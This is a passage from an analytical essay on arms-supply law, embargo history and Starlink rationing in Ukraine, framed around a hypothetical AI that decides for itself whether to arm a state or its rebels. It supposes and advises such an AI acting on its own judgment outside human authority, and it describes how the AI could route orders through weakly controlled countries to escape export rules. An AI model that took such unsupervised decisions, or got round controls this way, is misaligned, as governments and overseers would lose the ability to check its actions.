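1. The transfer would violate a binding Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo.
2. It would violate another treaty that the state has joined.
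3. The state knows, when it authorises the transfer, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed against civilians or other war crimes.

If none of these applies, Article 7 requires an exporting state to assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security or could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must then consider ways to reduce these risks, such as a programme agreed with the buyer. If an "overriding" risk remains, it must refuse the export. SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the same sequence. The treaty doesn't define "overriding", so a state that wants to export has considerable discretion. If new facts emerge after approval, the treaty encourages the state to reassess the export but doesn't require it to.

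Knowing that arms *would* be used for a crime is a much higher standard than thinking they *could* be, but a state can't avoid the prohibition by failing to investigate. The campaign group Control Arms (2026) points out that Article 6 also implies a risk assessment, and that the duty falls on the state as a whole, so officials should gather any relevant information that any part of the government can reasonably obtain.

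Suppose A wants strike drones for use in B's region, where A's air force has bombed markets every week for a year. If A has made clear that the drones will join those raids, Article 6 forbids the transfer. If A's record is mixed, the exporting state must weigh the risk under Article 7, and a lock that keeps the drones out of the region would count as a way of reducing that risk. An AI that read A's orders and tracked its aircraft would give the exporting state far more knowledge than exporters usually have, so the state could approve fewer sales in good faith.

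### Aiding another state's wrong

The treaty covers listed weapons, while Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, covers aid of any kind. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit an internationally wrongful act is responsible for helping if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. In 2007, the International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law, which binds all states.

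The Commission's commentary limits the rule to cases where the helper intended to facilitate the wrong and its aid contributed significantly, even if the aid wasn't essential. Lawyers dispute the intent requirement because few suppliers want their customers to commit crimes. A state that sends A fabricators, knowing that A will use them to make shells for an attack on a village, might say that it only wanted A's cities to survive. That shouldn't excuse the state if the attack is practically certain, but it could cite the commentary in its defense.

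Article 16 covers help given to states, so it doesn't directly apply to arming B. The Nicaragua judgment partly covers such cases. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for giving the contras a manual that encouraged crimes, including the "neutralizing" of judges and police officers, but it did not attribute such crimes by the contras to the United States.

### Lauterpacht on the Bosnian embargo

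One judge thought that a supplier can also do wrong by withholding weapons. In September 1991, as Yugoslavia broke up, the Security Council banned arms deliveries to the whole country. The ban still applied to Bosnia after it became independent the next spring, although Serb forces had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. Bosnia sued what remained of Yugoslavia for genocide, and in 1993 it asked the Court to recognise its right to obtain weapons. The Court declined, because it could make orders only for the two parties to the case, not for the states enforcing the embargo.

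Elihu Lauterpacht, Hersch's son, sat in the case as the judge whom Bosnia had appointed. In a separate opinion, he reasoned as follows:

1. Security Council decisions take priority over states' duties under other treaties.
2. They can't take priority over *jus cogens*, which includes the ban on genocide.
3. The embargo had apparently left Bosnia's Muslims less able to defend themselves, and this imbalance had helped Serb forces to carry out ethnic cleansing.
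4. By enforcing the embargo, UN members might therefore be supporting genocide without knowing or wanting it. If so, the embargo may have stopped binding them.

Lauterpacht admitted that several of these steps were debatable, and his opinion is not binding. He thought it would be difficult to say that states then had to send Bosnia weapons, and he asked only that the Council take the problem into account. The third step depends on how the embargo affected the fighting, which judges are poorly placed to determine during a war.

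Tang's argument is about states that stop others from supplying, which is worse than declining to supply. He notes that states generally have no legal duty to assist victims, except under particular obligations such as those in the Genocide Convention. But if an AI controls nearly all advanced production, its refusal to supply A would have much the same effect as an embargo. If B's forces were committing genocide, a state that controlled the AI would find it hard to defend refusing to send A even air defence. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that states must use the means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, and it expected more of states with more influence over the people committing it.

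### Do fabricators, software and remote services count as arms?

*The Arms Trade Treaty* covers eight categories of weapons, from battle tanks to small arms. It also covers their ammunition, and parts exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble the weapons. It does not mention machine tools, software or services, so it applies to a crate of ten rifles but not to a fabricator that can make a thousand.

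National export controls require firms to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and firms that ignore them face fines or prosecution. The United States added some metal 3D printers to its list in 2024. The European Union's rules can also require a licence for unlisted production equipment if the buyer's country is under an arms embargo and the equipment is meant for making military goods.

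| Supplied to A | Arms Trade Treaty | US and EU export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Strike drones | Large ones probably count as combat aircraft; small converted ones are doubtful | Licence for military models |
| Fabricators | Outside | Licence for some advanced machines, and for others if the destination is under embargo |
| Weapon designs and control software | Outside | Licence, even for electronic transfers |
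| Remote targeting or repair of weapons | Outside | Licence under US rules on defence services; European rules vary |
| Ordinary buses | Outside | Usually none, unless sanctions apply |

Neutrality law is harder to put in such a table because "war material of any kind" is so vague. Tang reads the phrase to include some sharing of cyber-defence intelligence, even by private firms. On that reading, remote targeting for A's drones would surely count as war material.

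### Whom the rules bind when an AI supplies

If a company decides to equip A and its AI only runs the factories, the law treats the company like any other exporter. The company needs a licence, and the state that grants it is responsible for meeting its own treaty duties. The US government has already controlled foreign access to an AI in this way, through its limits on Anthropic's Mythos model.

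If the AI decides for itself, no court can try it, because the law places these duties on states, companies and people, but the state where its factories are located is still bound by them. A 1970 UN declaration, which the International Court of Justice relied on in the Nicaragua case, forbids states even to "tolerate" armed activities aimed at overthrowing another state's regime. A government that let an AI in its territory arm B couldn't defend itself by showing that no official had approved the supply.

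An AI could still get around these rules. If it had factories in thirty countries, it could fill each order from whichever had the weakest controls. If the fabricators were already in A, only a design file would have to cross a border, and if the AI also ran on computers in A, nothing would. A's own law would then be the only law that clearly applied, and A would have little reason to block the supply because it wants the drones.

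An AI that chose whom to supply should follow at least the rules that would bind a state in its place. Governments have agreed to most of these rules, and outsiders can check whether the AI complies. But legal permission isn't enough, since A's consent to strikes in B's region doesn't protect the villagers who live there.

Air defence for those villages poses a harder conflict. The AI has good moral reasons to provide it, but a state could not lawfully fly it there without A's consent or the Security Council's authority. The AI should ask for both. Meanwhile, it can offer people on both sides shelters, air-raid warnings for civilians and seats on buses, which the Nicaragua judgment would probably allow as humanitarian aid.

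## What have arms supplies and embargoes done to past wars?

Elihu Lauterpacht's argument about Bosnia depended on the factual claim that an arms embargo on every side had helped the side with more weapons. Much of the moral debate depends on similar claims. For example, Pattison expects arms to prolong a war, while Finlay expects them to let a popular movement show its strength. Past wars provide some evidence about these claims, but they can't fully isolate the effect of the weapons, because nobody can rerun a war without them.

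### Muskets in New Zealand, 1818–1840

In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes in New Zealand fought one another with muskets bought from European traders. Keane's *Musket wars*, an entry in the country's official encyclopedia, dates most of the fighting to between 1818 and 1840 and puts the deaths at around 20,000. Other estimates go as high as 40,000.

The first muskets in New Zealand were so slow and unreliable that trained warriors with clubs were more effective, according to NZHistory, the government's history website. In about 1807 Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, took some into battle against Ngāti Whātua and lost, although Ngāti Whātua had only traditional weapons.

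Larger numbers of muskets changed this. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika stopped in Sydney on his way home from England and traded the presents his English hosts had given him for at least 300 muskets. Keane gives the 1820 price of a musket as 200 baskets of potatoes, so 300 would have cost 60,000 baskets. Hongi Hika then defeated one tribe after another between Auckland and Rotorua.

According to Keane, tribes began the arms race with a few poor guns, which did more to frighten the enemy than to kill. They then worked to buy hundreds, and eventually had all they needed. Muskets mattered most when a tribe that had them fought one that did not, so the worst period came while some tribes were ahead of others. The tribes that had fallen behind bought their own guns and rebuilt their fortified villages, with a trench behind the inner stockade and bundles of green flax to deaden the shot.

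NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* says that by the 1830s campaigns had become too costly, and warfare gave way to economic rivalry. Equal arms may have contributed to this change, but European diseases were also killing many people by then, and conquest continued where the victims had no guns. In 1835 two tribes invaded the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres to the east, and killed or enslaved the Moriori, who had taken no part in the arms race.

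Historians disagree about how far muskets caused the wars. Angela Ballara sees the wars as a continuation of older customs of retaliation, which guns made more destructive. James Belich has suggested calling them the "Potato Wars". Only men could grow the traditional sweet potato, because of the rituals it required, and they fought mainly in summer. Women and slaves could grow the European potato, which freed men to fight for longer, fed war parties on long marches and could be traded for muskets. If Belich is right, a supplier who sent only seed potatoes would still have helped sustain the fighting. A fabricator locked to farm tools could also help A fight by freeing farmers to become soldiers.

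Missionaries led by Henry Williams refused to trade muskets or powder, and the Ngāpuhi withheld food to pressure them. Merchants sold the guns anyway. Outsiders also supplied transport. In 1830 a British captain, John Stewart, carried a Ngāti Toa war party to Akaroa in his ship. The party captured a rival chief there and later tortured and killed him.

### Spain's leaky embargo, 1936–1939

In July 1936 a group of generals rebelled against the elected government of the Spanish Republic. Their best troops were in Morocco, and most of the navy had stayed loyal to the government, so General Francisco Franco asked Germany for aircraft. Hitler agreed within days and sent about twenty Junkers 52s, a type that airlines also flew. By October they had carried more than 13,000 soldiers to the mainland. Many historians consider this airlift more important than any later delivery of weapons.

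France and Britain feared that the Spanish Civil War would spread, so in August 1936 they arranged the Non-Intervention Agreement, under which 27 states eventually promised not to send arms to either side. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union signed the agreement but broke it. Germany and Italy armed Franco, and Italy sent him a total of about 75,000 troops. The Soviet Union armed the Republic.

The Republic was the recognised government and would normally have bought weapons openly. Instead, it shipped 510 tonnes of gold, nearly three quarters of Spain's reserves, to Moscow and spent most of it on Soviet supplies. It bought its other weapons through middlemen. Poland, which had also signed the agreement, disguised its sales as deals with customers in Latin America and elsewhere. Historians have identified 54 such shipments. Most of the equipment was obsolete or worn out, and the Republic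 overpaid for it by 20 to 30 per cent.

Enforcement went badly too. In April 1937 the signatories posted warships off the Spanish coast, and Germany and Italy took part in the patrols. After Republican aircraft bombed one of the German ships, a German squadron shelled the port of Almería and killed about twenty civilians.

Historians still argue about whether the Non-Intervention Agreement caused the Spanish Republic to lose the civil war. Gerald Howson's *Arms for Spain* (1998) documents how little usable equipment the Republic got for its money and how the Soviet Union overcharged it. Michael Seidman's *The Victorious Counterrevolution* (2011) gives more weight to how well Franco's side fed its soldiers and managed its economy. These explanations are compatible, since a government that overpays for weapons has less money for food.

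The agreement also gave power to the states that broke it. Because the democracies would not sell it arms, the Republic came to depend on Stalin, whose advisers and local allies gained influence over its army and police. An AI that refused A while other suppliers remained would risk the same result, so it should consider who A would turn to next.

### Bosnia, 1992–1995

The UN embargo on Yugoslavia was more effective than the one on Spain, and this made its effect more unequal. When the Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia in May 1992, it left most of its heavy equipment with the Bosnian Serbs. In the war, which killed about 100,000 people, the Bosnian Serbs had several hundred tanks and the mainly Muslim government had a few dozen at most.

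By 1993 the United States wanted to lift the embargo for the Bosnian government. Britain and France, which had peacekeepers in Bosnia, objected. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, warned that lifting it would create a "level killing field". He and others expected that the Serbs would attack before the new weapons arrived and that the peacekeepers and aid convoys would leave. In 1994 the US government quietly chose not to object when Iran sent weapons through Croatia, which kept a share. In Bosnia, as in Spain, the embargo gave an opening to a supplier that the governments behind it would not have chosen.

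The fighting ended in the autumn of 1995, after Croatian and Bosnian government forces had retaken large areas and NATO had bombed Serb positions. The parties reached a peace agreement in November. People who think the embargo prolonged the war point out that the Serb leaders compromised only once they were losing ground. Defenders of the embargo can reply that the ground offensives succeeded alongside NATO aircraft and a rebuilt Croatian army, neither of which would have been there in 1992. Ending the embargo earlier would probably have saved some towns and exposed others to a Serb offensive, and nobody can say with confidence which effect would have been larger.

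The title of political scientist Dominic Tierney's 2005 article *Irrelevant or Malevolent?* refers to the two main criticisms of UN arms embargoes in civil wars. Critics say that states either ignore the embargoes or comply with them, which benefits the better-armed side.

Refusing both sides has worked better where both depended on the same supplier. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, the United States and Britain cut off arms to both. Many writers credit this with helping to end the war quickly. But the cutoff also led both countries to look for other suppliers and build up their own arms industries, so another cutoff would have had less effect.

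### Longer-range weapons for Ukraine

Ukraine's allies neither refused weapons nor supplied everything at once. They rationed by range.

| Date | Step | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The US sends HIMARS rocket launchers after Ukraine promises not to fire into Russia | 80 km |
| May 2023 | Britain announces Storm Shadow cruise missiles | 250 km |
| October 2023 | Ukraine first fires ATACMS, a US ballistic missile, in a shorter-range version | 165 km |
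| April 2024 | The US confirms sending the longer-range version | 300 km |
| May 2024 | The US permits strikes with shorter-range weapons just inside Russia, near Kharkiv | 80 km |
| November 2024 | The US permits ATACMS strikes inside Russia | 300 km |

In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that, besides relying on promises, the United States had secretly altered the HIMARS launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles, even if Ukraine got some from another country. This is an example of end-use control, which is any way a supplier limits or checks how a recipient uses what it received.

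The caution came from fear of nuclear war. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that in the autumn of 2022 US intelligence saw about an even chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if its forces in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia did not use one then, and it did not attack a NATO country after any of the steps in the table. Two days after Ukraine first fired ATACMS into Russia, Russia launched a new intermediate-range missile with no nuclear warhead at the city of Dnipro.

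Supporters of the gradual approach take this as evidence that it worked, while critics take it as evidence that Russia's threats were empty and that Ukraine could have had everything in 2022. Both views fit what happened, because Russia's reaction to small steps is little evidence of how it would have reacted to one large step.

There is better evidence about the effects of delay. In the summer of 2022, HIMARS rockets destroyed many Russian ammunition depots, and Russia moved its depots out of range. In 2024, when Washington was debating whether to allow ATACMS strikes inside Russia, US officials said that about 90 per cent of the Russian aircraft dropping glide bombs were already at bases too far away to hit. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, replied that about 250 other military sites were still within range. The delays therefore gave Russia time to adapt,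 but they didn't make the later weapons useless. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many people died as a result.

Caution was easiest to defend in the autumn of 2022, when the risk seemed highest and the allies had little experience of how Russia would react. The case for it weakened with every step Russia tolerated.

### Do outside supplies make civil wars longer?

Four cases are too few to show what usually happens, but political scientists have also compared large numbers of civil wars. They often estimate a hazard, which is the chance that a war still under way will end in the next month or year. If that chance is 20 per cent every year, a war lasts five years on average. If outside support halves it to 10 per cent, the average becomes ten years.

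*Third-party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts* (Regan 2002) applied this method to 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, 101 of which had outside interventions. Regan expected interventions to shorten wars because he assumed that outsiders were trying to manage the conflict, but wars with interventions tended to last longer. Among wars with interventions, those where the intervention favoured one side tended to be shorter than those where it was neutral.

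In *Blocking Resolution*, Cunningham (2010) examined what intervening states wanted in every civil war since the Second World War. Wars lasted substantially longer when these states pursued goals separate from those of the people fighting. He gives two reasons: any settlement then needs one more party's agreement, and that party suffers less from the fighting than the people who live there. These interventions had a much larger effect than interventions in general, and Cunningham suggests that they may account for the familiar finding that intervention prolongs wars.

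The kind of support matters as well. *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* (Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed, 2017) classifies support by how fungible it is, meaning how easily the recipient can turn it to other uses. Rebels can spend a million dollars on rifles, bribes or wages, so the government can't tell how much stronger they have become and doesn't know what terms to offer. Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, a summary of the study, reports that wars in which rebels received money were less than half as likely to end as wars in which they received other support. Wars tended to be shorter when foreign troops supported the rebels and longer when they supported the government.

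Weapons are a borderline case. Sawyer and colleagues group guns with money, and find that both make a war less likely to end. The summary instead treats weapons as easy for an opponent to assess, since more guns make a more dangerous enemy. Sawyer and colleagues' own grouping seems more realistic, because rebels can sell rifles, store them or hand them to allies.

The effect on deaths depends on how the two sides fight. Matthew Moore's study, on which Pattison relied, found that major weapons from abroad made wars deadlier when rebels got them and longer when governments imported them. *Military Technology and Human Loss in Intrastate Conflict*, which covers 1989 to 2011, found that government arms imports made no difference to the number of battle deaths where rebels were weak and avoided open battle. The same imports multiplied the deaths where rebels had become at least as strong as the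 army and fought it in the open.

The effect of outside support also depends on what the rebels want. *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support*, a dissertation, separates rebels who want to take over the central government from separatists. It finds that modest support lengthens separatist wars when it comes from a state about as strong as the government under attack. If B wants to break away, its backer may be giving it just enough help to keep the war going.

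### Why outsiders' wars may be harder to end anyway

All these comparisons face a selection problem because outsiders don't join wars at random. Suppose 100 wars each have a 40 per cent chance of ending in any year, and another 100 each have a 10 per cent chance. Wars in the first group last two and a half years on average, and those in the second last ten. If outsiders join 25 wars from the first group and 75 from the second, perhaps because short wars end before anyone can get involved, the wars they join will last 8.1 years on average, against 4.4 for the rest, even if their help has no effect on how long the wars last. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that intervention nearly doubles the length of a war.

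Researchers can allow for measurable differences, such as terrain, poverty or the strength of the rebels. They can't easily measure how much the two sides hate each other, or whether a foreign government has good private information that its allies are about to lose. The same difficulty affects studies of how wars start. Peace Science Digest points out in another summary that arms imports may help cause a civil war, but a government may also import arms because it already expects one.

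One way around this problem is to study changes in arms supply that began outside the recipients' own war. *Transmission of Violence through Arms Trade Networks* (2021) finds that when one civil war ends, imports of small arms rise in countries where other civil wars continue. The end of a war on another continent has little to do with how hard the recipients' war is to end, so it allows a fairer test of the effect of arms than a foreign ally's decision to help. The finding also supports Pattison's worry that weapons move on to new conflicts.

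*Civil War Termination* (2013) covers 119 civil wars that ended and looks closely at the histories of 30 chosen at random. One side gaining or losing foreign support was a common cause of the ending, which fits Regan's result for one-sided interventions. Foreign support can end a war if it changes which side is stronger, but it can prolong the war if it only keeps a losing side fighting.

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it can't rule out |
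|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the length of many wars | Regan; Cunningham; Sawyer and colleagues | Which kinds of support go with longer wars | Outsiders chose wars that would have lasted anyway |
| Using a change in supply that began elsewhere | *Transmission of Violence through Arms Trade Networks* | Whether a new supply of weapons changes a war | The distant event affected the war in some other way |
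| Reading case histories | *Civil War Termination* | What happened just before a war ended | The war would have ended then without it |

Studies of peace after a war have the same weakness. In 1999 the strategist Edward Luttwak argued that outsiders who stop a war early prevent the victory or exhaustion that would make peace last. Etienne and Peters tested this in *Give War a Chance Revisited* and found that civil wars without outside intervention were less likely to start again. That supports Luttwak, but the reason could also be that outsiders stay away from wars that are easier to settle.

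Diplomacy has a better record. Regan and Aydin (2005), in *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars*, found that mediation greatly reduced how long civil wars were likely to last. When they accounted for mediation, economic interventions also seemed able to shorten wars. Mediators may prefer wars whose leaders are already willing to talk, which would make mediation look more effective than it is.

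### Threatened embargoes and careless sponsors

Lisa Hultman and Dursun Peksen (2017) studied sanctions and battle deaths in African civil wars from 1989 to 2005. Violence was lower where arms embargoes were in force, which is encouraging for a supplier that wants to refuse both sides, but higher where embargoes were threatened. Threats may increase violence because a side expecting to lose its supplies has an incentive to buy weapons and fight while it still can. Countries may also face threats because violence there is already rising.

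Pattison also worried that rebels with foreign sponsors are more likely to attack civilians. Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood (2014) compared records of foreign support with records of deliberate attacks on civilians. They found that rebels committed fewer abuses when their sponsors were democracies with active human rights lobbies, and more when they had several sponsors, because no single sponsor could discipline them.

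An AI that was A's only supplier would be in a strong position to insist on restraint. But this would only work if the AI cared about the abuses at least as much as such a democracy does, and if A believed the AI would stop supplying it. B would be harder to restrain, because even if the AI gave it something, B could ignore the conditions and rely on its backer.

### Does expected rescue encourage rebellion?

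Alan Kuperman, a political scientist, argues that merely expecting foreign help can start a war. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), he borrows an idea from insurance, where people covered against a loss take less care to avoid it. He thinks a vulnerable minority that expects rescue may rebel against a state strong enough to slaughter it. The state then takes revenge on civilians, and the rescuers come late or not at all.

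His main cases are Bosnia and Kosovo. Bosnia's Muslim leaders sought independence in 1992 although Serb forces were much stronger, and he argues that they did so because they expected international recognition to bring protection. In Kosovo, ethnic Albanian guerrillas attacked Serbian police in the late 1990s, expecting reprisals that would draw in the West. After Serbian forces killed many civilians, NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, and the killing and expulsions at first got much worse.

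Kosovo fits the theory quite well, since some of the guerrillas later said that this had been their plan. But Kosovo's Albanians had spent most of the 1990s resisting peacefully, and the negotiators who ended the Bosnian war had ignored them. They may have learned that outsiders reward violence, which is a more specific problem than the promise of rescue. Bosnia fits less well. Once Croatia had left Yugoslavia, Bosnia's Muslims could choose only between a dangerous independence and a state that Serbia would dominate. They might have chosen independence even without any hope of rescue.

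If Kuperman is right in general, rebellions should become more common as humanitarian intervention becomes more common. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams (2012) looked for such a rise in armed conflicts and mass killings and did not find one. This is evidence against a large worldwide effect, though the prospect of intervention could still have encouraged a few rebellions without changing the totals much.

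In a 2013 article on Libya, where NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, Kuperman also estimated that the intervention made the war about six times longer and raised the death toll at least sevenfold. These figures depend heavily on his judgement that Gaddafi was about to win and would not have massacred the people of Benghazi, the rebels' main city.

There is better evidence that expected help changes how governments behave. In *Preventing Civil War*, Cunningham (2016) studied states that can count on a more powerful state's protection. Dissidents in these states see no chance of winning by force, so civil wars are rarer. But their governments feel safe from revolt and repress their people more, which increases grievances and leads to other kinds of protest. Powerful states may also choose clients that were already repressive, which could explain part of this pattern.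 Still, a lasting promise of protection could make A treat B's region worse, even if it prevented the next rebellion.

Kuperman recommends that outsiders not rescue rebels who provoked the violence, unless the state's response is grossly disproportionate. He also recommends that they do more for groups that protest peacefully, which is the more useful advice for an AI. The AI should offer medicines, buses and a hearing to people in B's region who did not fire on anyone, so that joining B isn't the only way to get its attention.

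### What past wars suggest about A and B

The evidence is least favourable to the strike drones. With its foreign backer, B is strong enough to attack A's cities, so this looks like the kind of war in which government arms imports multiply deaths. None of the studies tests air defence separately, because they count all major weapons together or all outside support together. The argument for interceptor drones therefore still rests mostly on what they do. The New Zealand case gives it some support, because the rebuilt villages helped tribes with fewer guns survive, and their trenches could not be used to attack anyone else's home.

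Supplying A with overwhelming force might well end the war quickly. That would be a success by the measure used in studies of war duration, even if A then took revenge on B's region. An AI relying on such figures would need to add the deaths and repression after the ceasefire, which most of these studies leave out.

Refusing both sides would work best if the AI also refused B's backer. Otherwise the policy would resemble the one in Spain, where one side's allies kept supplying it while the recognised government overpaid for old rifles. Before refusing, the AI should also compare what A and B already have. If one of them has most of the heavy weapons and attacks civilians with them, an effective refusal would repeat the mistake made in Bosnia.

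If the AI decides to stop supplying weapons, Hultman and Peksen's finding is a reason to do so without months of public warnings. This conflicts with the duty to give notice to people who have come to rely on the supply. The AI could mostly reconcile the two by giving long notice for medicines, spare parts for power stations and air defence, and very little for anything A or B could use to attack.

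This AI would have more to give than any past supplier, so we can't assume its supplies would have effects of the same size as those in these studies. But the mechanism that Sawyer and colleagues describe would probably still apply. Fabricators are even more fungible than money, since money can buy only what someone is willing to sell. If A received ten fabricators, B could not tell whether they were making water pumps or shells, or how many A would have next year, and so would find it very hard to judge what settlement to accept. The AI could reduce this uncertainty by sending finished goods instead and publishing exactly how many it had sent, but then B's commanders would know how many interceptor drones they had to overwhelm.

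Māori tribes that had fallen behind had years to buy muskets and rebuild their defences, and Russia had months to move its depots, but fabricators that copied themselves every month could leave B no time to adapt. If B's leaders expected this, they might attack at once with all their forces, as Hurd expected the Bosnian Serbs to do if the embargo ended. The AI should therefore get A's air defences working and evacuate as many civilians as possible from the city before it announces a decision about the fabricators.

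## What happened when satellite internet was rationed in Ukraine?

Since 2022, Ukraine's army has depended on satellite links from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. Someone in the United States can slow down or cut these links without touching the terminals. The United States had much less control over the HIMARS launchers it sent to Ukraine. It altered them beforehand because, once they had crossed the border, it controlled little except the supply of rockets. SpaceX's control over its satellite links is the closest real case to an AI that can still adjust its drones and fabricators after delivering them.

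### Starlink and Starshield

Starlink, SpaceX's commercial internet service, has more than 11,000 satellites that connect directly to terminals about the size of a folded newspaper, according to *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, a Reuters explainer from October 2026. An army can therefore stay online where shelling has cut the cables.

Starshield is the version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for governments and armed forces. It has stronger encryption and its own terminals, but its traffic travels over the same satellites. Ukraine gets access to it through an agreement with the US government, according to *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026). The boundary between Starlink and Starshield is unclear even for the Pentagon, Starshield's largest customer. Earlier in 2026, SpaceX and the Pentagon clashed over military drones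 in the war with Iran. SpaceX argued that some customers paying Starlink's price of roughly $5,000 per terminal should have been using Starshield, which costs five times as much.

### Sevastopol and Kherson, 2022

In September 2022, Ukraine sent naval drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson at first wrote that Musk had told his engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. After Musk denied this, Isaacson corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, found that it didn't, and asked Musk to extend it, but Musk refused.

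Musk's reason was that SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied that the ships Musk had spared later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities and killed children.

Musk's concern about complicity is weaker than his concern about escalation, since sinking an invader's warships is not normally wrong. Escalation was a serious worry that autumn, when US intelligence agencies feared a Russian nuclear strike. Musk later said he would have switched the service on if the US president had ordered it, so he did not claim that the final decision had to be his.

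The other episode of that autumn is more troubling, if it happened as Reuters reported in 2025. TGRT Haber's *Elon Musk’tan savaşın dengesini değiştiren emir*, a Turkish summary of the investigation, says that Musk ordered SpaceX to withdraw coverage from areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including parts of the Kherson region. Three people told Reuters that he gave the order to an engineer, Michael Nicolls, who told his team they had to carry it out. Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with each other and with the drones watching Russian troops, and their artillery lost the information it needed to aim. A senior Ukrainian officer said a planned encirclement at the town of Beryslav collapsed as a result.

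Reuters' sources said Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke a nuclear attack, and former White House officials confirmed that US security officials had shared such fears with him. Musk had said publicly that SpaceX would never cut off Ukraine's service. Ukraine still recaptured Kherson that November, so the outage can't have decided the campaign, though people may have died because of it.

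The same fear would then have led Musk to do two different things. He declined to start a service at Sevastopol, but near Beryslav he would have ended one that soldiers were using in the middle of a battle. Ending a service in use needs a much stronger justification, because the soldiers had built their plans around it. But even the refusal at Sevastopol surprised the Ukrainians, whose boats were already on the way. If SpaceX had told them in advance where coverage ended, it could have refused without spoiling an operation.

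US officials responded by negotiating with Musk. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, had to arrange a deal that would stop Musk from shutting the system down completely, according to Antena 3's *Secretele discuţiei Elon Musk*, which relays reporting by The New Yorker. Kahl recalled telling Musk that turning it off would not end the war.

In March 2025, Musk promised that Starlink would never switch off its terminals in Ukraine or use them as a bargaining chip. Kauno diena's *Muskas* reports that in the same exchange he said Ukraine's lines would collapse without the service. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said Poland was paying about $50 million a year for it. He warned that Poland would look for another supplier if SpaceX proved unreliable, and Musk replied that there was no substitute.

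### Cutting off Russian units, February 2026

Russian forces had also obtained Starlink terminals. According to the independent Russian news site Meduza (2026), a Russian drone unit called Rubikon used them in late 2025 to steer drones by live video into vehicles on the Pokrovsk–Dnipro highway, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in western Donbas.

SpaceX responded in February with two limits, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). It restricted the service to terminals on a whitelist of approved devices, and it made any terminal in Ukraine restart if it moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes. Ukraine's own fast drones stayed connected because they had access to Starshield.

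Ukrainian officials said the restrictions severely disrupted Russian units, while Russian officers played down the effect. Some Ukrainian troops also lost service because their terminals weren't registered. TechRadar later reported simply that Russia had lost access. SpaceX could ration access by user, as a rifle supplier can't, because it could check each terminal against a list that Ukraine helped compile.

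The measure also had a drawback for Ukraine that few people seem to have considered much at the time. It left Ukraine's fast drones relying on Starshield, the service Washington had the most say over. SpaceX had also now used speed to control how its service was used.

### The cap of October 2026

By the summer of 2026, Ukraine was sending Starshield-guided drones against Russian supply lines in occupied territory, sometimes more than 50 a day. Kyiv Post's defence correspondent, Stefan Korshak, cited Ukrainian sources who said these attacks had cut road deliveries of fuel by 60 per cent.

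Ukraine was also attacking oil refineries inside Russia with other drones. Donald Trump blamed those attacks for high fuel prices before the US midterm elections, though experts mostly blamed the war with Iran. On 9 October, his envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that they were frustrated by the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. The next day, Musk posted that "Zelensky has gone too far", according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX limits Starlink service for Ukraine’s high-speed military drones without prior warning*.

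Overnight on 13–14 October, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection whenever they moved faster than about 161 km/h (100 mph). Serhiy Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on military communications, said that Ukraine's forces had no warning and that several missions had failed. One army corps said it had lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at only 110–120 km/h. According to Meduza, the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h the following day and then rose again.

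Ukraine tested whether this was a fault. On 17 October, Zelensky said that specialists had driven terminals at 180 km/h in the European Union without losing the connection, according to Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026). Ukraine ran the test itself, but a fault would be unlikely to stop at the border and begin at a round number of miles per hour.

On 22 October, Trump told reporters that Musk had "put it back". But a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said the next morning that terminals were still losing contact at 161 km/h, according to *Ukraine’s Starshield access is still crippled* (Rushton, 2026). On 24 October, the ministry reported stable connections above 400 km/h.

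### Its reported return

On 12 November, Zelensky said that the cap had returned along the whole front line and over occupied territory. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the cap had caused 10 per cent of missions to fail on the first day, 50 per cent on the second and all of them on the third. The official did not say which missions, and nobody outside Ukraine's government has confirmed the figures. SpaceX told the technology site Ars Technica, "This is false. There has been no change," according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026).

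Two weeks later, Zelensky said that speeds were back to normal over land his government controlled. Two military sources told The Kyiv Independent that the cap now applied only over occupied parts of Ukraine (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

The situation was no clearer on 2 December, when Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Starlink still had speed limits, while US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had checked the previous evening and found it working as intended (LB.ua, *Сибіга*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since a system with a deliberate speed limit may be working as someone intended.

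### What a speed limit disables

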